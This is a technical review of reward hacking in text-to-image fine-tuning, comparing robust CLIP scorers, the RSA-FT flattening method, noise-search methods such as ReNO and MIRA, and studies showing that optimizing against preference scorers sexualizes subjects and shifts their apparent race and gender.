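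Besides showing examples, Ganz and Elad ran an evaluation on TEdBench, a benchmark of photographs with instructions for editing them. They scored the unedited photographs, pictures of noise, and edits made by Imagic, a strong editing system. They then attacked each image, changing each pixel value by at most 2/255, to lower the scores of the edits and raise those of the photographs and noise.

| Image | CLIP | CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
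|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagic's edit | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Unedited photograph | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

After the attack, ordinary CLIP scored noise as highly as it had scored the proper edits before. CLIP-JEM still ranked the images correctly, although the gap between its scores for edited and unedited pictures shrank from 0.021 to 0.009. When Ganz and Elad mixed uniform noise into the edited images, ordinary CLIP's score rose at first, while CLIP-JEM's fell. Robustness to attack and sensitivity to noise are useful in an evaluator, but these tests don't measure whether CLIP-JEM's scores agree better with people's judgments of ordinary edits.

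### CLIP as a judge of CLIP

Most of the scores for these pictures come from CLIP networks, so they are weak evidence of quality. In the CLIP-JEM comparison, the ViT-B/32 version had the highest similarity of the four, 34.5, but also the worst FID, 68.3. The CLIP network that measured similarity was also a ViT-B/32. The large network had better similarity with CLIPAG's augmentations, but a much better FID with CLIP-JEM's added loss.

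Ganz and Elad argue that scoring with ordinary CLIP networks should, if anything, favour pictures made with ordinary CLIP. This argument is reasonable for invisible patterns, but it doesn't cover visible shortcuts, such as a word from the prompt written across the picture, which many CLIP networks are likely to score highly. The scoring networks in the CLIPDraw comparison were also trained on LAION images, as was the network from which CLIPAG started. The aesthetic predictor uses CLIP features too, and Ganz and Elad collected no human ratings for CLIPAG or CLIP-JEM.

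FID is more independent because it uses Inception's features. Croce and colleagues provide another outside check with DINO, a vision network trained on images without captions. For each of 100 MS-COCO photographs, they searched for an image whose embedding in each version of CLIP matched the photograph's embedding, rather than a prompt's. They then used several networks to measure how similar each reconstruction was to the original.

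| Judge | Made with ordinary CLIP | Made with FARE | Made with TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| CLIP after TeCoA | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| DINO | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| DINO after FARE | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Ordinary CLIP's reconstructions look like noise to a person, yet they got a nearly perfect similarity score of 0.99 from ordinary CLIP and 0.64 even from the robust CLIP trained with TeCoA. Similarity scores from different networks aren't directly comparable, but the order within each row is informative. The robust reconstructions scored far higher on both versions of DINO, which matches how the pictures look. This is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond CLIP's own scores, although an embedding taken from a real photograph is an easier target than a prompt. Croce and colleagues found that text inversion produced less realistic images, possibly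 because CLIP places captions and images in somewhat different regions of its embedding space.

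## Flattening a preference scorer during fine-tuning

Ganz and Elad retrained CLIP to get a more useful gradient from it. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, leave the scorer as it is and change the point at which training takes its gradient. Their method, RSA-FT, gives each image roughly the lowest score among slightly altered versions of it, so a high score counts for little if a small change would destroy it. Generators tuned this way got higher scores from the training scorer and two held-out scorers. Most of the gains were small, and the largest probably has little to do with reward hacking.

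### Fine-tuning as an attack

Fine-tuning through the reward gradient resembles an adversarial attack on the scorer, whose weights stay fixed while training changes the images it receives. An attacker may change a given image only slightly. Fine-tuning has no such limit, but the images must still come from the generator's denoising steps and decoder.

Kim and Sim infer that reward hacking occurs where the scorer is sharp, meaning that a tiny change to the image greatly changes the score. They cite Kawar and colleagues' robust guidance as evidence that a less sharp network helps. The analogy suits adversarial noise better than it suits a bias toward saturated colour, because a garish picture can keep its high score under every small change.

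### The lowest score nearby

RSA-FT replaces the score $r(x,c)$ of image $x$ for prompt $c$ with a flattened score,

$$\tilde r(x,c) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} r(x+\delta,\,c),$$

where $\rho$ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Finding the exact minimum would be slow, so Kim and Sim take one step of length $\rho$ against the reward gradient:

$$\delta = -\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x,c)}{\|\nabla_x r(x,c)\|}.$$

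Training then raises $r(x+\delta, c)$. For a small radius $\rho$, this is about $r(x,c) - \rho\,\|\nabla_x r(x,c)\|$, so training in effect penalizes the generator for images where the scorer's gradient has a large norm.

Take an invented image of two numbers, $u$ for something people care about and $v$ for a meaningless pattern, and let the scorer be

$$r(u,v) = u + 20v^2.$$

Let the generator's two weights be $u$ and $v$, with current values $(0,\ 0.1)$ and a score of 0.2. The reward gradient is $(1,\ 4)$. An ordinary update with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the image to $(0.1,\ 0.5)$ and raises the score to 5.1, and nearly all of that score comes from the meaningless pattern.

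With $\rho = 0.1$, RSA-FT first steps back along the gradient to about $(-0.024,\ 0.003)$, where the gradient is $(1,\ 0.12)$. It then applies that gradient to the original image and arrives at $(0.1,\ 0.112)$, with a score of 0.35. The useful part of the update is the same as before, but the part along the pattern shrinks from 0.4 to 0.012.

The method has to be applied early, though. If training had already reached $v = 0.5$, stepping back would reduce the pattern's gradient only from 20 to 16. The method also works only if the gradient changes within the neighbourhood. If the scorer were $u + 4v$, the gradient would be $(1,\ 4)$ everywhere and flattening would change nothing. Like randomized smoothing, it would leave intact the invisible pattern worth 3.1 points in the earlier linear scorer.

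### Shifting the weights as well

Kim and Sim also flatten the score with respect to the generator's weights. They borrow this from sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, a general training method from 2020. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss $\ell$, while SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low when they shift a little:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho}\; \ell(\theta + \epsilon).$$

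This has the same form as adversarial training, with the disturbance in the weights instead of the input. For a generator that maximizes a score, the unfavourable shift is

$$\epsilon = -\rho_w\,\frac{\nabla_\theta r}{\|\nabla_\theta r\|}.$$

The neighbours of an image are now the images the generator would produce with slightly different weights. They may differ from the original in overall colour or layout, which tiny pixel changes can't alter.

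Each update of the full method goes as follows.

1. Draw starting noise and a prompt, and generate an image.
2. Compute the pixel shift $\delta$ from the score's gradient with respect to the image.
3. Compute the weight shift $\epsilon$ from its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Generate from the same noise with the weights $\theta + \epsilon$, add $\delta$ to the result, and score it.
5. Take the gradient of this score, treating $\epsilon$ as a constant, and apply it to the original weights $\theta$.

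Generating and differentiating twice roughly doubles the computation per update. The scorer never changes, so it remains as easy to fool as before in attacks outside this procedure.

### Sharpness during a training run

To test whether sharpness goes with poor quality, Kim and Sim measured the average drop in score within the neighbourhood,

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,r(x) - \min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} r(x+\delta)\Big],$$

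again with a single gradient step. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and followed $S$ through training, using PickScore and ImageReward as stand-ins for human preference. The correlation between sharpness and quality was −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward.

These figures can't show that sharpness causes bad pictures, because both sharpness and picture quality change with training time. Suppose sharpness rises steadily from 1 to 10 over ten checkpoints while PickScore falls steadily from 21.5 to 20.6. Their correlation would be −1 whatever the cause, and PickScore would correlate equally well with the checkpoint number. Correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next would remove most of this shared trend. Comparing runs with equal HPSv2 scores but different sharpness would be better still.

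Kim and Sim note that they could have searched for the minimum with several steps, but that the one-step version "correlates best with generalization performance". Choosing the measure for its correlation may also have inflated that correlation, as this kind of selection tends to do.

Flattening the score and observing what happens is more direct evidence, since it intervenes on sharpness instead of just recording it.

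### Results on three generators

Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four reward-gradient methods, with HPSv2 as the training scorer. Three of them, DRaFT-LV, AlignProp and ReFL, appeared earlier. The fourth, DRTune, takes gradients through only a tenth of the denoising steps, spaced evenly, and, like ReFL, estimates the clean image directly from a late step. The table gives results on the HPD prompts, the test set that comes with HPSv2. HPSv2.1 is an updated version of HPSv2, and its scores are multiplied by 100 here. Each arrow goes from the result without RSA-FT to the result with it.

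| Generator and method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.903 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 or 1.452 |
| SDXL, original | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
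| ReFL | 31.21 → 32.66 | 22.66 → 23.08 | 1.039 → 1.111 |
| DRTune | 32.36 → 33.74 | 22.78 → 22.94 | 1.095 → 1.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, original | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| ReFL | 31.22 → 31.43 | 22.37 → 22.41 | 1.151 → 1.168 |
| DRTune | 31.31 → 31.86 | 22.33 → 22.41 | 1.162 → 1.212 |

DRTune has two ImageReward figures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 because Kim and Sim's main table disagrees with their text and ablation. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because the table's printed gain of 0.61 looks like a misplaced decimal point in 0.061, and 0.842 plus 0.061 is 0.903. The HPSv2.1 and ImageReward gains printed beside the Stable Diffusion 3 scores are also wrong, since they repeat the SDXL gains and don't match the scores. The true HPSv2.1 gains on Stable Diffusion 3 are between 0.21 and 0.55 on these prompts.

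Flattening improved AlignProp by far the most, but the plain version hardly fits the description of reward hacking, because its HPSv2.1 score was only 1.36 above the original generator's, while ReFL's was more than 11 above. AlignProp takes its gradient through a random, often large number of denoising steps, and Clark and colleagues had found that such gradients explode. The plain run may have failed to learn, in which case flattening helped by stabilizing training. Running AlignProp with a lower learning rate or a stricter cap on the gradient's length would test this explanation.

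The Stable Diffusion 3 runs look more like mild reward hacking. ReFL and DRTune both raised HPSv2.1 but slightly lowered PickScore. Flattening brought PickScore back to just above its original level, though the differences are only a few hundredths of a point. Flattening also slightly raised all three scores on Flux.1-dev, another large generator.

In every row of the table, flattening raised the training score along with the other scores. A defence that only stopped the generator from exploiting the scorer would normally lower the training score, because exploits help raise it. Flattening therefore seems to make training more effective, whether or not it also makes the scorer harder to exploit.

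Kim and Sim report that 17 participants judged pictures from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. They preferred the flattened version for visual quality in 57.2% to 65.4% of cases, depending on the generator and method, and for agreement with the prompt in 56.9% to 67.9%. All eight results favoured RSA-FT. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the study is too small for definite conclusions, and they don't report the number of comparisons, so readers can't calculate the margin of error.

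They also measured how far the tuned generators had moved from the original, using the FID between their images and the original's. With ReFL, flattening reduced this distance from 76.36 to 48.70. With DRTune, flattening increased it from 88.82 to 92.92, so staying close to the original can't be the general reason for the higher scores. None of these measurements tests for diversity collapse. Jena and colleagues' argument still applies, because a flattened score also has a top-scoring image.

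### Which perturbation helps

The appendix tests the pixel shift and the weight shift separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each cell lists the HPSv2.1 score, then the PickScore. AlignProp's starting values differ slightly from those in the main results.

| Method | Neither | Pixels only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 / 20.67 | 27.30 / 20.82 | 27.83 / 20.78 | 28.28 / 20.91 |
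| AlignProp | 25.12 / 20.35 | 30.98 / 21.22 | 31.56 / 21.43 | 32.02 / 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 / 21.96 | 35.67 / 22.01 | 35.77 / 22.01 | 35.81 / 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 / 21.91 | 35.09 / 21.83 | 34.81 / 21.83 | 35.57 / 21.92 |

Kim and Sim conclude that each shift improves every score and that the two reinforce each other. The DRTune results contradict the first claim, since each shift alone lowered PickScore and the weight shift alone also lowered HPSv2.1. The second claim holds only for DRTune. For AlignProp, the pixel shift alone added 5.86 points of HPSv2.1 and the weight shift alone added 6.44, but together they added only 6.90, so their effects seem to largely overlap.

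That overlap has some theoretical support. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper on language models, shows that if small changes to a model's weights barely lower its expected reward, small changes to its outputs barely lower that reward either. The proof assumes the reward is smooth, which may not be true of an ordinary image scorer.

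The pixel shift is puzzlingly small. Kim and Sim tried radii of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and chose 0.01. If this is a Euclidean length, spread evenly over the 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 image, it changes each value by about 0.00001, roughly a 350th of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The radius is also a fiftieth of the one Kawar and colleagues used. Unless the code measures the radius on another scale, the scorer's gradient would have to change considerably over this distance for the shift to matter. A control run with random shifts of the same length would show whether the direction of the shift contributes to the improvement.

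With DRTune on Stable Diffusion 3, the larger radius of 0.1 gave an HPSv2.1 of 31.20 and a PickScore of 22.245, both slightly below plain DRTune. Flattening the scorer over the much larger distances between natural and oversaturated pictures would be a different and harder task.

### How independent are the held-out scorers?

Most of this evidence comes from PickScore and ImageReward, which have much in common with the training scorer. PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned CLIP models. ImageReward is a little less similar because it starts from BLIP, and *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes it as giving more weight to agreement with the prompt than PickScore does.

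Related scorers can still favour different colours. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) used several scorers to train models for inpainting (filling in missing parts of a picture). HPSv2 favoured bright light, complex composition and vivid colours, while PickScore favoured dim light, simple composition and muted colours. A generator that had only become more vivid under HPSv2 would tend to score lower on PickScore. Flattening raised PickScore in every row of the main table, so extra vividness is unlikely to explain the gains.

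Other biases may be common to all of these scorers. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), an earlier inpainting study, suggests that HPSv2 and many other scorers share biases. Training on HPSv2's choices beat most alternatives on public scorers, but for one of the two inpainting models, GPT-4's evaluation clearly favored training on PickScore's choices. The scorers probably share a weakness in detecting malformed objects, because HPS did no better than guessing on Hong and colleagues' pairs of clean and faulty pictures.

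### Is a robust preference scorer impractical?

Kim and Sim flatten the score during fine-tuning because they consider it impractical to train a robust preference scorer, which would need a very expressive model and a lot of labelled data. The evidence that it is impractical is weak, at least for scorers built on CLIP.

*Robust CLIP* (2024), which introduced the FARE method, estimates that adversarial fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP originally. CLIP's training went through 400 million images 32 times, while FARE goes through ImageNet twice, with ten attack steps per image and no labels. A developer could therefore start from a robust CLIP and fine-tune it on the human choices used to train HPSv2 or PickScore.

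Croce and colleagues did something close to this with NIGHTS, a collection of human judgments about which of two images looks more like a third. They fine-tuned a FARE-trained CLIP on these judgments without attacks. It then agreed with people 95.3% of the time, and 85.6% of the time under attacks of 4/255. Ordinary CLIP with the same fine-tuning reached 95.4% without an attack and 0.0% with one. Judging similarity is easier than judging which picture people will like, and Croce and colleagues suspect that NIGHTS needs only a few features. They leave guiding generators and assessing image quality to future work.

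Researchers have also made robust scorers of image quality, which rate a photograph without a prompt. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (2024) adds the size of the scorer's input gradient to its training loss. RSA-FT penalizes nearly the same quantity, but uses the penalty to change the generator rather than the scorer. Adversarial training is less straightforward for image-quality scorers because no one has rated the attacked photograph. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes one solution, which is to adjust the original rating by a measure of how much the attack altered the picture.

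For language models, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports that adversarially trained reward models reduce reward hacking. A comparable experiment for images would be to fine-tune one generator on an ordinary HPSv2 and another on an adversarially trained one, then have people compare the results at equal scores. This would take more compute with the newest scorers. HPSv3 has a base model of 7 billion weights, and every attack step requires a pass through all of them. Kim and Sim's objection is stronger for these larger scorers.

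### Other corrected scores

No other group appears to have published a replication of RSA-FT by December 2026. Several groups have tried other ways of correcting a scorer, and some of these address weaknesses that flattening does not fix.

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) adds a little noise to each picture, scores the noisy and clean versions, and uses a weighted difference of the two scores. This reduced reward hacking on a newer aesthetic predictor. For a linear scorer, the two gradients are identical, so they cancel when the weights are equal. The subtraction would therefore remove the universal pattern that flattening keeps, along with any useful preference that acts the same way on every image.

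Fine-tuning against HPSv2.1 tends to make pictures smooth and glossy. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) corrects this bias by learning a direction in the scorer's text embedding space while the generator stays frozen. It then fine-tunes the generator with the corrected score.

Small differences in score can cause problems in GRPO too. If two pictures score 0.301 and 0.299, dividing their distances from the mean by the standard deviation of 0.001 gives them advantages of 1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 0.4 and 0.2. He et al. tried leaving out the division. When they trained on GenEval, this raised the held-out HPSv3 score only from 6.73 to 6.91, still far below the original generator's 9.70.

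Combining several scorers is another common remedy. *Strong Reward Only* finds that this doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself, and that how well it works depends on how reliable the scorers are. It can also slow learning. When He and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward, text accuracy rose much more slowly than when they trained on it alone. Flattening can be added to such mixtures. When Kim and Sim trained on HPSv2, PickScore and an aesthetic score together, flattening raised the held-out ImageReward from 1.198 to 1.226 with ReFL and from 1.192 to 1.268 with DRTune.

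*CoRe* (2026) keeps retraining the scorer, as Adv-GRPO does, but for video. It updates the scorer's last layers five to ten times for every update of the generator. It also pulls the features of generated videos towards those of real videos that people preferred, because a generated video can match a real one's score without matching its quality.

For commercial-scale generators, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds separate penalties for known exploits. One penalty checks a single picture for garbled text that the prompt didn't request. Another compares the picture with the original generator's output for the same prompt, to detect a drift towards photorealism that is hard to recognize from one image. Both target visible changes far outside the neighbourhood that RSA-FT flattens, but developers have to notice each exploit before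 they can penalize it.

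## Keeping the ordinary scorer and restricting the search

Adversarial training, smoothing and RSA-FT all change the score or gradient that the optimizer follows. Another remedy is to keep the ordinary scorer and restrict how the optimizer can change the picture, as CLIPDraw did with its strokes and augmentations. Later methods build the picture from several resolutions at once, or fix a generator's weights and search only over its starting noise. These methods can avoid static, but they still exaggerate visible features that raise the score, which in pictures of people include apparent race and how much clothing someone wears.

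### Building a picture from many resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, optimize an image against ordinary CLIP without a generator. They write the image as

$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big),$$

where each $P_r$ is a picture of $r$ by $r$ pixels, enlarged to 224 by 224 before the sum. The coarsest is a single colour for the whole image and the finest has full resolution. The function tanh keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. Every gradient step adjusts all the components together to raise the similarity to the prompt.

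Building the image as a sum of components at different resolutions rules out almost no images, because the finest component could represent nearly any image by itself, but it changes how fast different patterns grow. Suppose there are only two components, one at full resolution and one at 28 by 28, and each value in the coarse one controls a block of 64 pixels. If the gradient is the same for all 64 pixels, the coarse value receives the sum of 64 equal terms, and the block brightens 65 times as fast as it would with the fine component alone. If the gradient alternates in sign like a checkerboard, the 64 terms cancel and only the fine component changes. Large shapes therefore appear long before fine static, and Fort and Whitaker stop after 100 steps.

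They also score 32 altered copies of the image at each step, with added pixel noise and random shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction. The shifts allow 12,769 positions, so an invisible pattern that works in only one of them adds very little to the score, as with CLIPDraw's augmentations.

Both parts seem necessary. Optimizing the pixels directly gave the usual noise. Adding augmentations and averaging the gradients of three CLIP networks gave some structure but no coherent picture. Adding multiple resolutions to these produced recognizable volcanoes, city streets at night and national flags, though the flags had visible errors. Repeated runs with one prompt produced different pictures. A single CLIP network was enough, but some CLIP networks worked badly for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker judged the pictures by eye, so their quality is hard to compare with CLIPAG's.

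They also point out that the pictures have the frequency spectrum of natural photographs, in which power falls with the square of spatial frequency $f$. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sum over resolutions would produce such a spectrum from a meaningless gradient. A component of resolution $r$ can hold detail only up to about $r/2$ cycles across the image, and its steps are larger by a factor of $(224/r)^2$. If the sum includes every resolution from 1 to 224, detail at a low frequency $f$ grows in proportion to

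$$\sum_{r=2f}^{224}\Big(\frac{224}{r}\Big)^2 \approx \frac{224^2}{2f}.$$

A gradient of equal strength at all frequencies would thus give an amplitude proportional to $1/f$ and a power proportional to $1/f^2$.

The recognizable content must come from CLIP, though, since the sum over resolutions can't supply it. Croce and colleagues got mostly noise when they searched over pixels with ordinary CLIP, but the gradients of similar networks can evidently produce an image of a volcano once filtered. The experiments therefore support the claim that a robust network's gradient needs much less filtering, but not the stronger claim that only robust networks have usable gradients.

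The two remedies also overlap. Averaging a score over noisy copies is randomized smoothing, so Fort and Whitaker never follow the gradient of the unsmoothed CLIP score. They report that the augmentations and the sum over resolutions work only together, and they have no complete theory of why the combination works so well.

Their search still finds visible shortcuts, such as writing the prompt into the picture. To prevent this, they subtract a multiple of the picture's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" from the score. Letters are large, coherent shapes, which this kind of search draws easily.

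### Searching over the starting noise

A fixed generator restricts the search in a different way, since every change has to pass through a network trained on real pictures. In *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) introduced DOODL partly because they expected changes to the starting noise to be more meaningful than gradient updates to pixels, which can satisfy a classifier without visibly changing the content.

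DOODL backpropagates through all 50 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion. To avoid storing every step, Wallace and colleagues use a reversible sampler that recomputes each intermediate image from the next one. After every update, they rescale the noise to its original length, because the generator was trained only on noise of about that length. A random draw of $d$ independent values has a length close to $\sqrt d$, which is 128 for the 16,384 values in Stable Diffusion's compressed images.

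When Wallace and colleagues used DOODL to raise an aesthetic score, human raters preferred the result in 58% of 128 comparisons and the original picture in 31%. When DOODL was compared with ordinary classifier guidance, they preferred DOODL 48% of the time and guidance 45%. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the aesthetic scorer gave higher scores to vivid colours and contrast, which a cruder method can produce just as well. DOODL was also more likely than guidance to warp the content.

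Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, made the search practical by using generators that need only one step. By their measurements, DOODL takes about 20 minutes per picture and ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds. For a generator $G$ and prompt $c$, ReNO changes the noise $\varepsilon$ to maximize

$$\lambda_{\text{reg}}\Big[(d-1)\log\|\varepsilon\| - \tfrac12\|\varepsilon\|^2\Big] + \sum_i \lambda_i\, r_i\big(G(\varepsilon,c),\,c\big).$$

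The scorers $r_i$ are ImageReward, HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIP. Eyring and colleagues combine them so that the weaknesses of any one matter less. They take 50 gradient steps, cap the length of each gradient, and keep the highest-scoring image from any step.

The bracket is the log probability of the noise's length, up to a constant. It peaks where $(d-1)/\|\varepsilon\| = \|\varepsilon\|$, which gives a length of $\sqrt{d-1}$, again about 128. It constrains only length, so if all 16,384 values were 1, the length would be exactly 128 and the penalty almost zero, although no random draw would look like that. The small number of steps and the cap on the gradient may therefore do as much as the penalty to keep the noise realistic.

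ReNO raised the one-step generator SD-Turbo's GenEval score from 0.49 to 0.62. People preferred SD-Turbo's pictures with ReNO to those without it in 77% of comparisons, and to those of the larger SDXL in more than 60%. Eyring and colleagues also left one scorer at a time out of the target and used it as a check. With ImageReward left out, SD-Turbo's average ImageReward score still rose from 0.55 to 1.24, and the score improved for 90% of the pictures. With CLIP left out, the CLIP score improved for 80%.

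The pictures also seem to have stayed diverse. The average similarity of pictures from 50 different starts, measured with DINO's features, fell from 0.77 to 0.71. Each picture has its own search, so there are no shared weights to make the pictures alike. Eyring and colleagues also count a fall in LPIPS, from 0.38 to 0.25, as added variety, but LPIPS normally measures how different two pictures are, so the fall may mean less variety.

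The choice of scorers still mattered. Optimizing for the CLIP score alone improved the colours and shapes that the prompts asked for but lowered the aesthetic score from 5.65 to 5.48. When Eyring and colleagues optimized for the aesthetic predictor's score, it went up but the pictures did not always look better.

### When the noise search goes too far

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied a noise search that raises the score much further. The method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), includes a penalty on improbable noise. With 45 animal prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised the average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 9.04. When the prompt asked for a fly, the result scored highly but contained no fly. When the target was darkness, DNO produced almost completely black pictures. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the pictures optimized for aesthetics to the original generator's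 only 42% of the time.

DNO keeps the generator's weights fixed but still has a lot of freedom, because it adjusts both the starting noise and the noise that the sampler adds at every denoising step. With 100 steps of 16,384 values each, it can adjust about 1.6 million numbers, about twice the 786,432 values in the finished picture. Zhai and colleagues found that DNO's score rose as they added sampling steps, as expected if having more numbers to adjust makes the scorer easier to exploit.

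They argue that limiting the noise can't solve the problem, because a tiny change in noise can produce a very different picture. Their proof uses a simplified generator in which each step multiplies the image by $\theta > 1$ and adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After many steps, the KL divergence between the outputs from starting points $z_1$ and $z_2$ is about

$$\frac{\theta^2-1}{2\sigma^2}\,(z_1-z_2)^2.$$

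For any particular generator, this still limits how far the output can move. The limit is useless in practice if $\theta$ is large, so the proof is a reason to doubt noise penalties but doesn't show that they must fail.

MIRA penalizes changes in the output instead, much as a KL penalty does in fine-tuning. The exact divergence from the original output is too hard to compute, so Zhai and colleagues substitute

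$$\beta\sum_t \sigma_t^2\Big(\|s_t(z_0)\|^2 - \|s_t(z)\|^2\Big),$$

where $z_0$ is the original noise, $z$ the optimized noise, and $s_t$ the generator's estimate at step $t$ of the direction towards more probable images. This compares only the sizes of the estimates. It can be zero for two very different pictures, and it can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is.

MIRA nevertheless kept its images close to the original generator's. By CMMD, which measures the distance between two sets of images, MIRA's images were 0.063 from the original set and DNO's were 0.281. In a study with 100 participants, people chose MIRA's images over DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons when the target was the aesthetic score. With HPSv2 as the target, MIRA won 55.8% of comparisons against DNO on SDXL and 63.4% against ReNO on a one-step version of SDXL.

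Much of MIRA's advantage on the aesthetic target may come from optimizing less. It raised the aesthetic score by only 0.28 points, to 5.65, while DNO raised it by 3.68. Generating 50 pictures and keeping the best one gave 6.11 in a third of the time. Comparing MIRA and DNO at equal scores would show whether MIRA's penalty finds better pictures or mostly stops the search early. MIRA was also tested against DAS, the fixed-weight search that did well in Lee and colleagues' comparison. When both had the same computing time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's pictures only 38% of the time, even though it was instructed to mark down vivid colours and extreme sharpening, the usual signs of over-optimization.

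### Changing the people in the picture

In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues used ReNO to look for changes that are harder to notice than black rectangles or missing flies because they leave each picture looking plausible. They applied it to three one-step generators, raising the score from one scorer at a time for 100 steps. The scorers were PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, CLIP and the aesthetic predictor.

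In the first experiment, the prompts asked for full-body photos of women or men, some with a stated race, in everyday situations such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. A separate classifier rated each picture for sexual content before and after the search, and Abdel Magid and colleagues flagged every picture rated above "neutral". PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of flagged pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin as a share of the visible person also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Some of the final pictures showed sexualized poses or nudity, although the prompts suggested neither.

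The second experiment used prompts that mentioned neither race nor gender, such as a photo of a doctor working in a hospital. For 15 occupations, Abdel Magid and colleagues first searched for starting noise that would make the generator draw a person of a chosen race and gender from such a prompt. They then ran ReNO and compared the person's apparent race and gender before and after. They classified each picture by its closest match in CLIP's embedding space among averaged portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender.

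| Scorer raised | Non-White subjects classified as White afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

People who appeared White at the start overwhelmingly still appeared White at the end. Raising the ImageReward score also changed more than 39% of the women into men, and raising the CLIP score changed 26%.

When Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the score instead of raising it, the subjects kept their apparent race more often, so the direction of the search mattered. Without this comparison, any further disturbance might have seemed enough to push the picture back to the generator's default, because the starting noise came from a search for pictures that the generator rarely draws from a neutral prompt. The exact percentages are less certain, because CLIP features also respond to lighting and style, and the method has to assign every picture to one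 of the eight groups.

A third experiment involved no optimization. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of existing pictures of similar people in similar settings, which differed mainly in race and gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest on average, even when the caption described a "dishonest" person. For occupations, the scorers tended to give higher scores to whichever gender holds more of those jobs in the United States. The matched pictures also differed in small ways, such as earrings or background, but the pattern recurred across datasets.

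Adversarial noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, since nobody had optimized these pictures against the scorers. The scorers already had the preference, and the search amplified it. One possible source of the preference is human raters. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) tested seven scorers, including HPSv3, for a bias towards attractive faces, and the bias persisted whatever the caption. ImageReward was comparatively less affected, and its raters' instructions put the least weight on personal or aesthetic preference. Text-image training is another source, because CLIP was not trained on human preference ratings and still shifted more than a third of the non-White subjects.

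### Would a robust scorer prevent this?

Adversarially training the scorer probably wouldn't stop a generator from turning a Black doctor into a White one or removing someone's clothes, for the same reasons that it doesn't prevent oversaturated colour. These changes are far too large for adversarial training to cover, and any bias in the human choices would stay in the labels.

FARE, the label-free method that Croce and colleagues used, shows the problem most clearly because it trains the robust network to reproduce ordinary CLIP's embeddings. Perfect training would leave the similarity of every training photograph to every caption unchanged. If CLIP scored one of two matched photographs higher before training, it would still do so afterward. The method would preserve CLIP's social associations along with what CLIP has learned about famous paintings.

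The other evidence is indirect but supports the same conclusion. Visible biases survived robust training in both Santurkar and colleagues' classifier and CLIPAG. A robust scorer could even speed up the drift, since less of the search would go toward patterns that no one can see. It could instead slow the drift if erratic gradients are part of the cause. One could test this by running ReNO from the same starting noise with ordinary CLIP and with a FARE-trained copy, then comparing the people in the pictures at equal gains in score.

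Robustness has a clearer use in filtering the results. Croce and colleagues tested whether CLIP could detect sexual or otherwise unsafe images by comparing them with known examples. Ordinary and robust CLIP were both more than 90% accurate on unaltered images. When an attacker changed each pixel by up to 8/255 to make unsafe images pass as safe, the robust version was still 75% accurate, while the ordinary one fell below 40%. Such a filter could catch many of the sexualized pictures, but not the change in apparent race, which appears only across many individually harmless pictures.

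## What a robust scorer gives up in accuracy

Robust training leaves many visible biases in place and usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. For the CLIP encoders that many image scorers use, accuracy falls by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, depending on the task. But robust encoders agree with people more than ordinary ones do when judging which images look alike.

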